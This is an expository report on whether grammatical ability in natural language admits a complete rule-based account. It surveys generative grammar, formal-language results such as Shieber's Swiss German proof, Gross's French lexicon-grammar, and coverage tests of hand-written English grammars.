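# Must a working ability have a rule-based account? The case of natural-language grammar

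## What would count as a rule-based account of an ability?

English speakers accept "the child ate" as a sentence and reject "the child devoured". They judge at once, but few can give a reason. Some will say, correctly, that "devour" needs an object, a phrase for the thing eaten. But this only restates the verdict, because it doesn't explain why "eat", which describes much the same act, needs no object. Buskin (2026) reports in *Modelling object omission availability in English transitive verbs* that even linguists, after decades of research, have no consensus on why some verbs can drop their objects and others cannot.

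Speaking grammatically is in this sense an opaque ability: it works although no one can state how. Philosophers call the knowledge behind such an ability tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that guides what people do but that they cannot put into words. The case raises a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Many people find it natural to reason as follows:

> People have the ability; therefore a comprehensive set of rules for it exists.

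In this report, a rule-based account of an ability is a set of rules that determines the correct output for every case the ability covers. For grammar, each case is a string of words, and the output is a judgment of whether the string is a sentence of the language.

The inference appears in textbooks. In an introduction to syntax, Sag, Wasow and Bender (2003) point out that a speaker can always add another "and on" to the sentence "Some sentences go on and on". English therefore has no longest sentence, and it has infinitely many sentences. Brains are finite and cannot store an infinite list, so they conclude that "there must be some more compact way of encoding the grammatical knowledge" that speakers have. This argument rules out a stored list, but whether it also establishes that there are rules depends on what counts as a rule. Sag and colleagues acknowledge that linguists very often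 object that a theory misses a generalisation, and that this objection assumes language is "rule governed". *Verbal behavior without syntactic structures* (2023), a critique of the field, lists three assumptions that nearly all linguists share under the heading of "dogma", including the belief that a set of formal rules generates the sentences of a language.

### Four senses of the phrase

In the weakest sense, a rule-based account is a *mechanical description*, meaning any exact procedure that reproduces the ability, however long or unreadable. Such a procedure for English would take a string of words and correctly determine whether it is grammatical. The procedure need not look like rules. If the number of cases is finite, a complete list of them would do. An exact simulation of a speaker's brain might also do, although it would consist of what Alan Turing called laws of behaviour rather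 than rules of conduct.

A *compact description* is an exact procedure much shorter than a list of all the cases. Grammarians have always wanted at least this much. In *Rules of Grammar*, Pullum accepts a comparison between grammars and data compression, on which a grammar expresses facts about sentences far more briefly than the sentences themselves could, and the smaller of two grammars that cover the same strings counts as better. But compactness is a modest demand, because if a language has infinitely many sentences, every finite procedure is shorter than the list, even one that would fill a library.

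We therefore need a stricter sense, the *usable rule book*, a compact description that a person can read, check and apply. The website Meaningness sets the limit at roughly a book weighing under ten kilograms whose rules a person can consciously follow. Most people who say that English "has rules" probably picture something like this.

*Operative rules* are the rules a speaker or system actually uses, as opposed to rules that merely fit its behaviour. Someone could write a perfect rule book for English without learning anything about what goes on inside its speakers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a critique of artificial intelligence, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the belief that human behaviour "must be formalizable" as a computer program. *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* (1996) separates two assumptions Dreyfus found behind the research he criticised.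 The "psychological assumption", that the mind itself works by manipulating symbols as a digital computer does, is a claim about operative rules. The "epistemological assumption" is that programs can formalise human thought, which a program could do while working quite differently from the person.

An ability can have a rule-based account in one sense and lack one in another, as a schoolchild's memory shows. Imagine a girl who knows her multiplication tables up to twelve and ten telephone numbers by heart. The tables have a mechanical description, which is a grid of 144 products, and a compact one, which is to multiply by repeated addition, so that seven times eight is eight sevens added together. Anyone can read and apply that instruction, so it makes a usable rule book. But the girl remembers 56 instead of adding, so the rule fits all her answers and plays no part in producing them (unless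 one counts each remembered product as a rule of its own). The list of her telephone numbers is also an exact description, but if the digits follow no pattern, nothing much shorter will reproduce them, so the numbers have neither a compact description nor a rule book. The two abilities look alike to an observer, who sees her hear a question and promptly give the right answer.

The words "right output" in the definition also need care. Pullum contrasts rules in the everyday sense with scientific laws. People can flout a rule, because it defines what is correct, but they cannot flout a law of physics. His example is a sentence that describes Watergate as a disaster "from which" Nixon's second term was destined never to recover "from". A reader may well understand the sentence and miss the doubled preposition. A procedure that exactly reproduced that reader's reactions would accept the sentence,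 whereas a grammar of standard English has to mark it as a mistake. So a complete description of how people behave with sentences is not yet an account of which sentences are correct, and an argument that establishes only the first does not establish the second.

### Existing, findable and found

It is easy to confuse the claims that an account exists, that people can find it, and that they have found it. If people have found an account, they can find it, and if they can find it, it exists. But an account could exist that people cannot find, or that they can find but have not found yet.

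Saul Kripke asked in 1982 what fact about a person could determine which rule of addition that person is following for all the sums they have never done. Pullum applies the puzzle to grammar, where the fact would have to determine the status of an indefinitely large class of sentences that no one has yet uttered. He points out that such a fact could exist without human beings being able to discover it. That is a separate issue from Kripke's question, which is what the fact could be.

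Finding an account is also difficult for a more practical reason. In the decades before 1957, American linguists worked toward mechanical methods for deriving a grammar from a body of sentences, and according to Pullum no such procedure exists today. A grammarian has to guess at rules and then test them. The testing never finishes, because a grammar that matches a speaker's judgments on a million strings may still fail to match the speaker's judgment on the next one. Sag and colleagues say their "ultimate goal" is a grammar that can be used to judge any arbitrary string of English words, but in the book they undertake to work toward a set of rules for "a large subset" of English sentences.

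Given this distinction, the lack of a finished grammar does not refute the inference, since one could still exist. The distinction also limits what a defender of the inference can claim. Even a proof that a mechanical description of English exists would give linguists no reason to expect that they will ever have a usable one.

### A grammar of six rules

A formal grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that determines a set of word strings. The most widely used kind, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, is the context-free grammar. It has a stock of words, a stock of category names such as "Verb", one category that serves as the starting point, and rules that each allow a single category name to be rewritten as a string of names or words. Here is a very small one, in which the upright bar separates alternatives:

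1. Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase
2. NounPhrase → the Noun
3. VerbPhrase → Verb
4. VerbPhrase → Verb NounPhrase
5. Noun → child | apple
6. Verb → ate | devoured

To generate a sentence, one starts from "Sentence" and rewrites until only words remain. Rule 1 turns "Sentence" into "NounPhrase VerbPhrase". Rule 2 turns that into "the Noun VerbPhrase", and rule 5 gives "the child VerbPhrase". Rule 3 replaces the verb phrase with a bare verb, and rule 6 supplies "ate", which gives "the child ate". Using rule 4 instead of rule 3 leads to "the child ate the apple".

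The six rules allow two noun phrases and six verb phrases, so they generate twelve strings. Ten are grammatical English, including "the apple ate the child", which is absurd, but Sag and colleagues distinguish bizarre meaning from bad grammar. The rules also generate two ungrammatical strings, "the child devoured" and "the apple devoured", because rule 3 lets any verb stand alone. A grammar's failure to exclude incorrect sentences is called overgeneration.

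The same grammar also undergenerates, meaning it fails to allow some correct sentences. It cannot produce "a child ate", "the hungry child ate" or "did the child eat?". Some omissions are easy to fix. Adding the rule Sentence → Sentence and Sentence yields "the child ate and the apple ate" and ever longer chains of the same kind, so seven rules determine infinitely many strings, which no finite list could do.

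Other repairs to a grammar introduce new errors. Sag and colleagues build a miniature grammar from two sentence patterns and six words, which generates forty well-formed sentences. They then add a pattern and two more words to cover "The dog looked big", but the enlarged grammar also allows the ungrammatical "The cat scratched big". A broad rule that fixes undergeneration will often cause overgeneration, and a rule narrow enough to avoid this tends to leave out good sentences.

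To get rid of "the child devoured", one can split the verbs into two classes. Call the verbs that may drop their object free verbs and the verbs that must keep it strict verbs:

1. Sentence → NounPhrase VerbPhrase
2. NounPhrase → the Noun
3. VerbPhrase → FreeVerb
4. VerbPhrase → FreeVerb NounPhrase
5. VerbPhrase → StrictVerb NounPhrase
6. Noun → child | apple
7. FreeVerb → ate
8. StrictVerb → devoured

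This version generates exactly the ten good strings. Removing two bad strings took two extra rules. Adding "slept", which never takes this kind of object, would require a third class and two more rules.

How large the repair looks depends partly on notation. Pullum observes that a rewriting rule taken alone implies nothing about English. Rule 1 does not imply that every sentence contains a noun phrase and a verb phrase, because some other rule might allow "Wow!" as a sentence. Only the whole set of rules has consequences, so it is hard to check the rules one at a time. He prefers to write grammars as constraints, each of which is true or false of a given sentence's structure. In that form the repair needs one statement: a clause with "devoured" as its verb has an object.

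Both notations still require knowing which verbs belong in which class. Buskin took 972 transitive verbs from a one-million-word collection of British speech and writing and confirmed that 133 of them appear both with and without an object. He counted the other 839 as non-alternating by subtraction, without annotating every use of every verb. He classed a verb as alternating only if between 5 and 95 per cent of its relevant uses had an object, so that a stray transcription error or false start would not determine its class. The membership lists therefore depend on the threshold he chose.

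A general principle would make the lists unnecessary, and linguists have proposed several. Rice suggested in 1988 that verbs whose meaning includes a manner of acting, such as "devour", tend to keep their objects, while neutral verbs such as "eat" can drop them. Resnik proposed in the 1990s that a verb can omit its object when it takes only a narrow range of objects, but "wear" takes a narrow range and does not seem to permit the omission. In Buskin's statistical models, the best predictor was a score computed from the words that occur with each verb in a very large body of text; measures of meaning added comparatively little. Such a score can classify many verbs correctly without giving a learner a rule to apply.

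Free verbs also differ among themselves. Someone who hears "I haven't eaten yet" doesn't need to know what food is meant, but "I won" makes sense only if the hearer can tell which game the speaker means. *Discourse and the acquisition of eat* (2009) distinguishes at least three semantic subclasses among English verbs that can omit the thing acted upon. A grammar that aimed to pair sentences with their meanings would therefore have to divide the free verbs again.

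### Why grammar is the standard test case

Many abilities are opaque, but few are as easy to study as grammatical ability. Nearly every adult has it. Examples are unlimited and easy to get, since anyone can make up a new string of words and ask a speaker whether it is grammatical. Researchers can therefore find counterexamples to a proposed rule quickly.

People have also made a long and serious effort to write down the rules of grammar. Jurafsky and Martin trace the study of grammar back to Pāṇini, who described Sanskrit some time between the seventh and fourth centuries BCE. *Grammar without Grammaticality* describes article after article in modern linguistics journals setting grammatical strings beside ungrammatical ones and looking for rules that generate only the grammatical ones. Hardly anyone has tried to write a complete set of rules for packing a suitcase, so the absence of one means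 little, but neglect is a much weaker explanation for the absence of a complete set of rules for grammar.

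## What did linguists set out to write, and what happened?

In *Language* (1921), the American linguist Edward Sapir wrote that no language is "tyrannically consistent" and that "all grammars leak." Every language has words and phrases that don't fit its general patterns. From the 1950s on, linguists tried to find out how extensive these exceptions are, and whether a grammarian with enough patience and enough rules could account for them all.

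### All the sentences and nothing else

Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) gave grammarians an exact target. In a passage that Fillmore quotes in *On Generativity*, Chomsky defined the grammar of a language L as a device that generates "all of the grammatical sequences of L and none of the ungrammatical ones". "Generates" here means that the rules of a generative grammar specify the sentences of a language, as a mathematical system specifies its well-formed formulas. The rules need not describe how anyone comes to utter a sentence.

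Fillmore, who counted himself a generative grammarian, valued this aim because it came with a test. A grammarian who finds a good sentence that the rules miss, or a bad string that they allow, knows the work is unfinished. Speakers' judgments decide which strings are good, and Chomsky proposed to rely on those judgments only where they are clear. For example, "I like ice-cream" is clearly a sentence and "ice-cream me the" clearly isn't. The linguist writes the simplest grammar that gets all the clear cases right, then accepts whatever it implies about the doubtful ones. By the time Fillmore wrote, this principle reassured him much less, because some of the most important arguments in syntactic theory depended on sentences that were very hard to judge.

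Linguists also came to expect a grammar to assign each sentence its correct structure and to rank ungrammatical strings by how ungrammatical they are. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky treated a grammar as a claim about something speakers have in their heads. Fillmore remarked that treating grammar this way gave its study new importance but made it hard to say in advance what would count as success.

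*Aspects* also distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on particular occasions. Performance includes slips of the tongue, changes of plan mid-sentence, and lapses of memory and attention. A grammar describes the competence of an idealised speaker who belongs to a perfectly uniform community and never has such lapses.

Pullum, in *Intuition and Decidability in Grammar and Number Theory*, gives examples of the gap this leaves between what is grammatical and what people accept. Speakers generally accept "Everybody whom everybody left departed" but reject "Everybody everybody left left", which means the same thing. Pullum counts both as grammatical and attributes the rejection to the effort of processing one clause inside another when each word also appears twice in a row. "The horse raced past the barn fell" strikes most readers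 as a mistake until they compare it with "The car driven past the barn crashed", which has the same structure.

The distinction is reasonable, since no one would revise arithmetic because a tired accountant added up a column wrongly. But it also lets grammarians blame performance whenever speakers reject a string that the rules generate. That excuse is convincing in Pullum's cases because speakers accept a parallel sentence. Without such independent evidence, grammarians could use it to dismiss any counterexample to any grammar.

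### A notation that could describe anything

Chomsky didn't think that context-free grammars, such as the six-rule grammar above, were adequate. In *Representation of Finite Utterances and the Automatic Parsing of Texts*, Gross dates Chomsky's arguments on this point to 1955 and 1956. The passive shows why a more powerful kind of grammar was attractive. A context-free grammar has to state which nouns can be the subject and object of "bite", and then state the same facts again, in reverse, for "be bitten by". Chomsky added transformations, which are rules that turn one sentence structure into another. One transformation turns the structure of "The dog bit the child" into that of "The child was bitten by the dog", so the grammar has to state the facts about nouns only once. A transformational grammar has a base of rewriting rules and a set of transformations that move, add or delete parts of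 the structures the base produces.

Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie, in *On the Generative Power of Transformational Grammars* (1973), asked which sets of strings such grammars could define. They proved that the answer is any set that a computer can list, meaning any set for which some program prints the members one after another so that each member appears eventually. One can see why in four steps:

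1. The logician Emil Post had shown in the 1940s that rewriting rules can generate every listable set if each rule may replace any string of symbols with any other.
2. Suppose that we now forbid rules that make a string shorter. We can still imitate a shortening rule by filling the gap with a dummy symbol. A rule that turns "xyz" into "x" becomes one that turns "xyz" into "xbb", where b is the dummy.
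3. With some further rules to keep the dummies out of the way, the new grammar generates the same strings as the old one, except that they contain extra b's.
4. A transformation that deletes every b restores the original set.

Pullum describes the padding in the second and third steps as a standard construction. Chomsky's theory required deleted material to be recoverable, but a grammar could still delete fixed, designated elements, so the requirement did not block the proof.

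Given the theorem, if someone establishes that English has a transformational grammar, we learn only that a computer could list the sentences of English. A transformational grammar also exists for the set of all strings of English words whose length is a prime number, and for any million strings picked at random. So the existence of such a grammar isn't evidence that English has a compact description, or one that a child could learn. For the claim that English has a transformational grammar to be informative, linguists had to restrict what transformations could do.

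A further problem is that a program that lists a language's sentences need not provide a mechanical description, which, as defined earlier, takes a string and determines whether it is grammatical. If a string is a sentence, it will eventually appear on the list. If it isn't, someone watching the list may never find out, and mathematicians have proved that for some listable sets no program can settle the question for every string. Fillmore knew that it can be hard to be certain a grammar excludes a string, but he set this aside as a technical matter of little concern to a working grammarian. Peters and Ritchie's result shows that transformational grammars can generate such sets, so a grammar of this kind could be finite, explicit and correct and still not amount to a rule-based account even in the weakest sense.

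### Nouns and verbs in Swiss German

While transformational grammars turned out to be too powerful to be informative, there was also a question about whether context-free grammars were too weak. Stuart Shieber answered it for one language in *Evidence against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language* (1985). Swiss German has subordinate clauses in which all the noun phrases come before all the verbs. "We let the children help Hans paint the house" comes out, after a phrase such as "Jan says that", as "mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche", or word for word "we the children Hans the house let help paint". Each verb demands a particular case, a form that marks the role of a noun phrase, and the noun phrases stand in the same order as the verbs they go with:

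| Noun phrase | Its case | Its verb |
|---|---|---|
| d'chind (the children) | accusative | lönd (let) |
| em Hans (Hans) | dative | hälfe (help) |
| es huus (the house) | accusative | aastriiche (paint) |

Replacing "em Hans" with the accusative "de Hans" makes the clause ungrammatical, because "hälfe" requires a dative. Lines drawn from each noun phrase to its verb would cross. In the corresponding standard German clause, the verbs come in the opposite order, so the lines would nest like brackets.

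To turn this pattern into a proof, Shieber considered clauses of any length in which someone lets someone help someone, and so on. The house and the painting stay the same throughout, so we can leave them out. We write a for an accusative noun phrase, b for a dative one, c for "let" and d for "help". Among the clauses that put all the accusatives before all the datives, and all the "let"s before all the "help"s, the grammatical ones have as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. For example, "aabccd" is grammatical but "aabcdd" is not. In general, the grammatical patterns have the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, where m and n can be any numbers.

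No context-free grammar generates exactly these patterns. Such a grammar rewrites one category at a time, regardless of what surrounds it, so it can keep two numbers equal only by adding an item on each side of a category in a single step, as the rule S → a S c does. It must therefore build the a's and c's in pairs around a middle part that contains the b's but not the d's. The b's and d's then come from separate parts of the derivation, so no rule can keep their numbers equal. Selecting the sentences of a context-free language that fit a simple template and renaming their words always produces another context-free language. Shieber obtained these patterns from Swiss German in this way, and they are not context-free, so Swiss German isn't either.

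The proof depends on case marking. Dutch has a similar crossing order but doesn't mark case on these noun phrases, so its strings show only that there are as many nouns as verbs, and a context-free grammar can ensure that. The proof also assumes that m and n have no upper limit. If Swiss German allowed at most five verbs in a row, there would be finitely many patterns and a context-free grammar could list them. Real speakers get lost after a few verbs, which Shieber attributed to performance. Someone who doesn't accept the distinction between competence and performance can therefore reject the conclusion.

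Shieber's result rules out context-free grammars for Swiss German, but it does not suggest that the language lacks a rule-based account. The rule that each verb governs the case of the noun phrase in the corresponding position is easy to state, and formal grammars slightly stronger than context-free ones can express it.

For English, nobody has excluded even that notation. Pullum calls it "by no means implausible" that a context-free grammar could generate exactly the sentences of English, and he refers to work, some of it his own, on why attempts to prove the opposite failed. Of course, the failure of those attempts doesn't supply anyone with the grammar. Nor would the grammar necessarily be easy to understand. Pullum gives a tiny example with three categories, S, A and B, and two words, a and b:

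- S → aB | bA
- A → a | aS | bAA
- B → b | bS | aBB

These rules generate exactly the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's. Anyone can apply them, but very few people could tell what they generate by reading them, and confirming it takes a proof.

### Twelve thousand French verbs

Linguists who wanted to write a grammar had to find the rules, and their own sense of the language was a poor guide to them. Pullum recounts an exchange from a conference whose proceedings appeared in 1962. Chomsky asserted that the verb "perform" can't take a mass noun as its object, since one can perform a task but not perform labour. When Anna Granville Hatcher asked how he knew, he replied that he was a native speaker. She pointed out that one can perform magic, and he had to withdraw the generalisation. After forty years of work on English syntax, Pullum would have guessed that no English sentence contains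 three consecutive occurrences of a preposition that requires an object, but Wells Hansen constructed one with "at at at". In a similar sentence, someone "was laughed at at at least three dinner parties". Native speakers are fairly reliable about single sentences of reasonable length, but a rule covers indefinitely many sentences, and neither speakers nor experts can survey those by intuition.

The French linguist Maurice Gross responded to this problem by checking rules against the whole vocabulary. In *Constructing Lexicon-Grammars*, he complained that linguists proposed rules from a few examples and never determined which words the rules applied to. Nobody had even compiled a reasonably complete list of English verbs with the prepositions they take, although learners constantly get the prepositions wrong. English speakers say "Max concentrates on his egg", for example, but not "Max concentrates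 at his egg".

His project, the lexicon-grammar of French, recorded such facts in tables. Each row is a verb and each column is a construction, such as a particular arrangement of objects and prepositions. A plus or minus sign shows whether the verb can appear in the construction. The tables covered about 12,000 verbs and about 400 properties, so a single grid for all of them would have about 4.8 million cells. Teams of six to ten linguists judged the sentences together, leaving out technical and obsolete verbs because their intuitions about these were unreliable.

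They found that no two verbs had the same set of properties. In the small grammar given earlier, dividing verbs into free and strict was enough to remove two bad strings. The French tables in effect make several hundred such divisions, which leave each verb in a class of its own. Gross concluded that a grammar has to describe verbs individually. He thought the same of idioms, which he found outnumbered ordinary sentences. Laporte reports in *In memoriam Maurice Gross* that Gross indexed 26,000 French verbal idioms.

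Gross still accepted some rules. He argued that the passive is a real one, because it applies to verbs as different in meaning as "amuse", "bite" and "corroborate". He compared other patterns to fossils, left over from rules that speakers once applied freely and no longer do. He thought some supposed rules were artefacts. Linguists had been confident of them when looking at a few sentences, but his team could not reproduce the judgments when it went through more of the vocabulary. He drew on this experience in his 1979 article "On the failure of generative grammar". Laporte describes it as an attack on the neglect of individual facts, and the *Foreword* to a volume in Gross's memory cites it for cases in which syntacticians had not tested general claims against such facts.

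The finding that no two verbs behave alike is compatible with strong regularities that have exceptions. With 400 yes-or-no properties, two verbs count as different even if they agree on 399, and adding properties to the table can only increase the number of differences. But the finding still counts heavily against the hope that a grammar could sort verbs into a few classes and then state everything in terms of those classes.

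It also doesn't support the idea that French has no rule-based account. A table of verbs and constructions is finite and explicit, and it settles the cases it covers. If the whole of French were like this, the language would have a mechanical description, though a very long one. But Laporte notes that even these tables don't record restrictions on tense. For example, one can say in French that a reward "was promised" to Luc by Marie but not, using the simple present passive, that it "is promised" to him by her.

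Generative linguists had an answer to this sort of criticism before Gross made it. Chomsky acknowledged in 1962 that many of his rules, perhaps all, had exceptions, which grammarians would have to list separately unless they found a more general formulation. But he held that the "discovery of exceptions to grammatical generalizations is of no consequence in itself" (quoted by Laporte). An exception mattered to him when it led to a better generalisation. Ludlow makes a related defence in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics* (2011). He argues that generative linguistics looks for the mechanisms that underlie language, as chemistry explains its facts by the properties of atoms, and that this search will often take priority over collecting more data. A theory of such mechanisms can succeed without accounting for every observation.

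This is a good defence of searching for explanations but a much weaker defence of the 1957 programme. A grammar that sets exceptions aside will leave out some good sentences or let in some bad ones, and the programme aimed to do neither. The defence also assumes that the exceptions are a residue around a core of general rules. Gross wanted to settle that factual question by counting, and an appeal to idealisation can't answer it in advance.

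### From the set of sentences to the speaker's mind

By the mid-1980s Chomsky had changed his definition of a language. Generative linguists had long treated it as a truism that a language is an infinite set of sentences. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky called a language in this external sense an E-language and dismissed it as an artefact. He held that linguists should study I-language, the internalised system in an individual speaker's mind. In 1992 he went further and wrote that the class of well-formed sentences "has no significance", as Itkonen quotes him in *Concerning the generative paradigm*. In the terms used here, linguists were now to look for operative rules rather than a description that merely fits the sentences.

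One can see this as a clarification, because two speakers might accept exactly the same strings while using different internal rules, just as a child can give the right products from memory without multiplying. A grammar could therefore pass the 1957 test perfectly and still be wrong about both speakers. Ludlow accepts that linguistics is a branch of cognitive psychology, though he doubts that psychology must confine itself to what is inside the head. The psychological aim was also present before the 1980s, in *Aspects*. Fillmore had found that the 1957 test did not do what he had hoped, and had concluded that grammatical research was most intelligible as an attempt to discover speakers' internal rules.

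Itkonen sees a retreat in Chomsky's 1992 claim that the concept "grammatical" has no known empirical justification. In the same work, Chomsky treats "John wondered what stories about us we had heard" as a good sentence and marks the version ending in "told" as bad. Itkonen argues that if the concept has no justification, neither does the mark. Linguists can't observe an I-language directly, so they rely mainly on conscious judgments about the sentences of a shared, public language, which is roughly what Chomsky had dismissed. Itkonen suspects that Chomsky gave up the notion of grammaticality because it is normative, meaning that it concerns how one ought to speak, and norms don't fit his view of linguistics as a natural science.

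The charge of inconsistency is not conclusive, because a linguist can treat a speaker's reaction to a sentence as evidence about the speaker's mind without supposing that such reactions divide all possible strings into two classes. But Itkonen is right that something was lost. Under the programme of 1957, anyone could show that a grammar was incomplete by producing a sentence it missed. Once the set of sentences has no significance, a missed sentence is at most a clue. Some of the field's leading theorists had also stopped trying to write a complete grammar, so for the later decades, neglect does partly explain why none was finished.

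### A grammar in prose

Other linguists continued to describe English in detail. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002), by Rodney Huddleston and Geoffrey Pullum with collaborators, has twenty chapters and over 1,800 pages. It is written in prose for human readers, and Pullum describes it as an informal survey of what a precise account of the rules would have to cover.

The book is impressively accurate. In a review article also titled *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, Culicover agreed with well over 99 per cent of the book's judgments about what is acceptable and what sentences mean. That figure applies to the examples the book discusses and doesn't measure coverage, the share of sentences in real text that a grammar can analyse.

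In several ways the book comes close to being a usable rule book, but many of its rules depend on what the reader already understands. For example, its rule for "the" is that the speaker expects the hearer to be able to identify what the phrase refers to. A person can follow that, but an exact procedure would also need a rule for when such an expectation is reasonable, and Culicover suggests that this is where the complexity lies. The book also relies on its readers to recognize bad sentences. Even a book of this length can't list everything that speakers don't say, and Culicover attributes to it the position that once one has described what is possible, "the impossible goes without saying". This is literally true of a generative grammar, which excludes any string that its rules don't produce, but readers of a prose grammar have to work out for themselves where each pattern stops.

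Even so, Culicover takes seriously the idea that the book could be the basis for a complete description of what native speakers know about English. Pullum draws a more definite conclusion from it. He and James Rogers observed in 2008 that the book represents sentences with familiar tree diagrams, except that in certain noun phrases two branches lead to the same word. For example, in "few of her friends", "few" is both the determiner and the head of the phrase. They showed that a fairly weak logical language can describe these structures. A theorem that John Doner published in 1970 shows that if this logical language can describe a set of trees, the strings of words along the bottom of those trees form a context-free language. The book's approach therefore implies that English is context-free, although the book never says so.

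Pullum concludes that a context-free grammar for English "almost certainly" exists in principle. If someone wrote it down, a known algorithm could use it to determine whether any English sentence contains, say, the sequence "of of of". The conclusion assumes that English is a definite set of strings and that whatever the *Cambridge Grammar* leaves out resembles what it includes. But Pullum says that nobody has a full and exact grammar of English, and that the *Cambridge Grammar* is not in anything like context-free form. To convert it, someone would have to replace every appeal to the reader's understanding with an explicit rule.

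## How much real text do written grammars cover?

Several groups of linguists have written grammars explicit enough for a computer to apply. A program called a parser takes a grammar and a sentence and looks for ways the rules could build that sentence. Each way is called an analysis, and it groups the words into phrases. If the parser finds no analysis, the grammar has either missed a good sentence or correctly excluded a bad one. Researchers can run a parser over thousands of sentences of ordinary text to measure how many the grammar fails to analyze.

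### What coverage leaves out

The usual measure is coverage, the share of those sentences that receive an analysis. It is easy to get a perfect score. These two rules cover the whole of English:

1. Sentence → Word
2. Sentence → Word Sentence

A grammar that accepts every string of English words would cover all real English text, but it would also accept "ice-cream me the". A coverage figure therefore means little unless we also know how readily the grammar accepts ungrammatical strings, and ordinary text contains too few of them to show this. A test suite, which is a collection of examples that linguists compile to illustrate individual constructions, can include ungrammatical strings on purpose. The suite described in the XTAG Project's *TSNLP* has 1,409 grammatical sentences and phrases and 3,036 ungrammatical ones.

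The XTAG team ran its own hand-written grammar of English on the suite. The team first removed 42 items that were labelled grammatical but that it judged ungrammatical, such as "Her and him succeed". The grammar parsed 61.4 per cent of the remaining 1,367. Such scores depend a good deal on what the compilers happened to include. For example, the grammar failed on all 33 occurrences of "used to", which account for about one in sixteen of its failures.

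Coverage also doesn't measure how many analyses a sentence receives. "The child ate the apple on the table" has two, because "on the table" may describe the apple or the place where the child ate. Adding "in the kitchen" raises the number to five. The new phrase may describe the eating, the apple or the table, but it can't describe the apple if "on the table" describes where the child ate. A third such phrase raises the number to fourteen. People rarely notice the alternatives because they know which meaning is likely. A grammar that allows hundreds of analyses for a sentence still covers it, but someone or something has to choose among them.

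### The English Resource Grammar

Linguists at Stanford have been building the English Resource Grammar by hand since the early 1990s. They put most of the detail in the dictionary and keep the rules for combining words few and general. Each dictionary entry assigns a word to a type, and the type determines what the word can combine with, as the classes of free and strict verbs did in the earlier small grammar. The version of July 2003 had about 10,500 entries, some 600 types and 77 rules for combining words and phrases. It used 131 types for verbs alone, far more than the small grammar's two classes but far fewer than Gross's tables of French verbs would require.

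In 2004 Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tested this version on unfamiliar text in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*. Its developers had worked mainly from conversations about scheduling and emails about online shopping. The researchers took a random sample of 20,000 strings from the written part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. They excluded every string with an unknown word other than a name or number, because the grammar could not handle such words. They then checked whether the grammar's analyses of the remaining strings included a correct one.

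| Strings | Share of the previous row | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contain only words the grammar can handle | 32% | 32% |
| Receive at least one analysis | 57% | 18% |
| Receive a correct analysis | 83% | 15% |

The 15 per cent figure is low mostly because the grammar's dictionary was small. The grammar correctly analysed about 47 per cent of the strings whose words it could handle, which is the better guide to how much of English syntax its rules captured. It typically covered more than 80 per cent of new material of the kinds its developers had worked with.

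To find out why a string had failed, the researchers reworded it slightly and checked whether the grammar could then analyse it. Gaps in the dictionary caused 40 per cent of the failures. Usually the dictionary had an entry for the word but not for the relevant use, as when it listed "table" as a noun but not as a verb. Missing or overly strict constructions caused another 39 per cent. The developers already knew about some of these, such as noun phrases used to address someone, but had not thought of others, such as the one in "He's a hell of a nice guy". In a further 11 per cent, the string was ungrammatical or just a sequence of names and numbers, such as an address. The rest were mostly technical problems and stock fragments like "Small world".

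Strings of ten to twenty words received 64 analyses on average. The 83 per cent figure therefore means that a correct analysis was among those produced, and a person still had to pick it out.

The grammar has since grown considerably. Flickinger's *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (2018) describes a version with a dictionary of 40,000 words, 1,400 types and 250 rules for combining words and phrases. He tested it on 58,000 sentences from eight sources, counting a sentence as covered only if an annotator had confirmed a correct analysis. Coverage on that stricter standard ranged from 89 per cent for Wikipedia articles to 98 per cent for customer emails. It was 93 per cent for *Wall Street Journal* articles, up from 88 per cent for the version four years earlier, although better annotation software may account for a point or two of the gain.

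These results are much better than those of 2004, but they come from a different sort of test. For years, the developers had kept analyses of the test sentences and updated them together with the grammar. The grammar had also been built partly on text like the customer emails. The 2018 version would probably score lower than 93 per cent on a random page of English.

Some of the gain also came from rules that overgenerate. English allows "systems analyst" and "weapons production" but not "flowers garden". The older version had no general rule for compounds that begin with a plural noun and listed frequent first words such as "systems" individually. The 2018 version has general rules for these compounds. The analyses of 1,055 sentences in the collection use these rules, which also accept "flowers garden".

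### Counting kinds of noun phrase

The number of rules for combining words and phrases in the English Resource Grammar more than tripled from 2003 to 2018. To find out whether a list of such rules ever ends, in 1987 the British linguist Geoffrey Sampson sorted the noun phrases in a 40,000-word sample of British English into types and counted how often each type occurred. In *The Need for Grammatical Stocktaking*, Sampson (1993) wrote that the result "tends to suggest that there is no finite bound" to the constructions of English.

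He later repeated the count on a larger and more carefully annotated collection, about 130,000 words of published American English, and reported it in *Grammar without Grammaticality*. He counted two noun phrases as the same type if their immediate parts had the same labels in the same order, from a set of a hundred labels. The collection contained 34,914 noun phrases. The most common type, a singular personal pronoun, accounted for 3,749 of them. There were 2,904 types that occurred only once, which together made up 8.3 per cent of all the noun phrases. One of these was "Fulton County, which receives none of this money", which consists of a proper noun, a common noun, a comma and a relative clause.

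Let y be the share of noun phrases that belong to types occurring no more than once in every x words. Sampson found that y is close to 3.1 × x^(−0.3). Because the exponent is small, the share falls slowly as x rises. If the formula continued to hold in much larger collections, the shares would be as follows:

| Types that occur at most once in | Share of all noun phrases |
|---|---|
| 131,302 words (the collection itself) | 1 in 12 |
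| a million words | 1 in 20 |
| a billion words | about 1 in 160 |
| a trillion words | about 1 in 1,300 |

This is a long tail, in which a great many very rare types together make up a noticeable part of the language. The formula also implies that ten times as much text would contain about five times as many types that occur only once. Sampson reports that Richard Sharman of IBM likened a grammar to a coastline, which shows more detail the closer one looks. Sampson adds that no one can give the exact shape of France, but one can do much better than calling it hexagonal.

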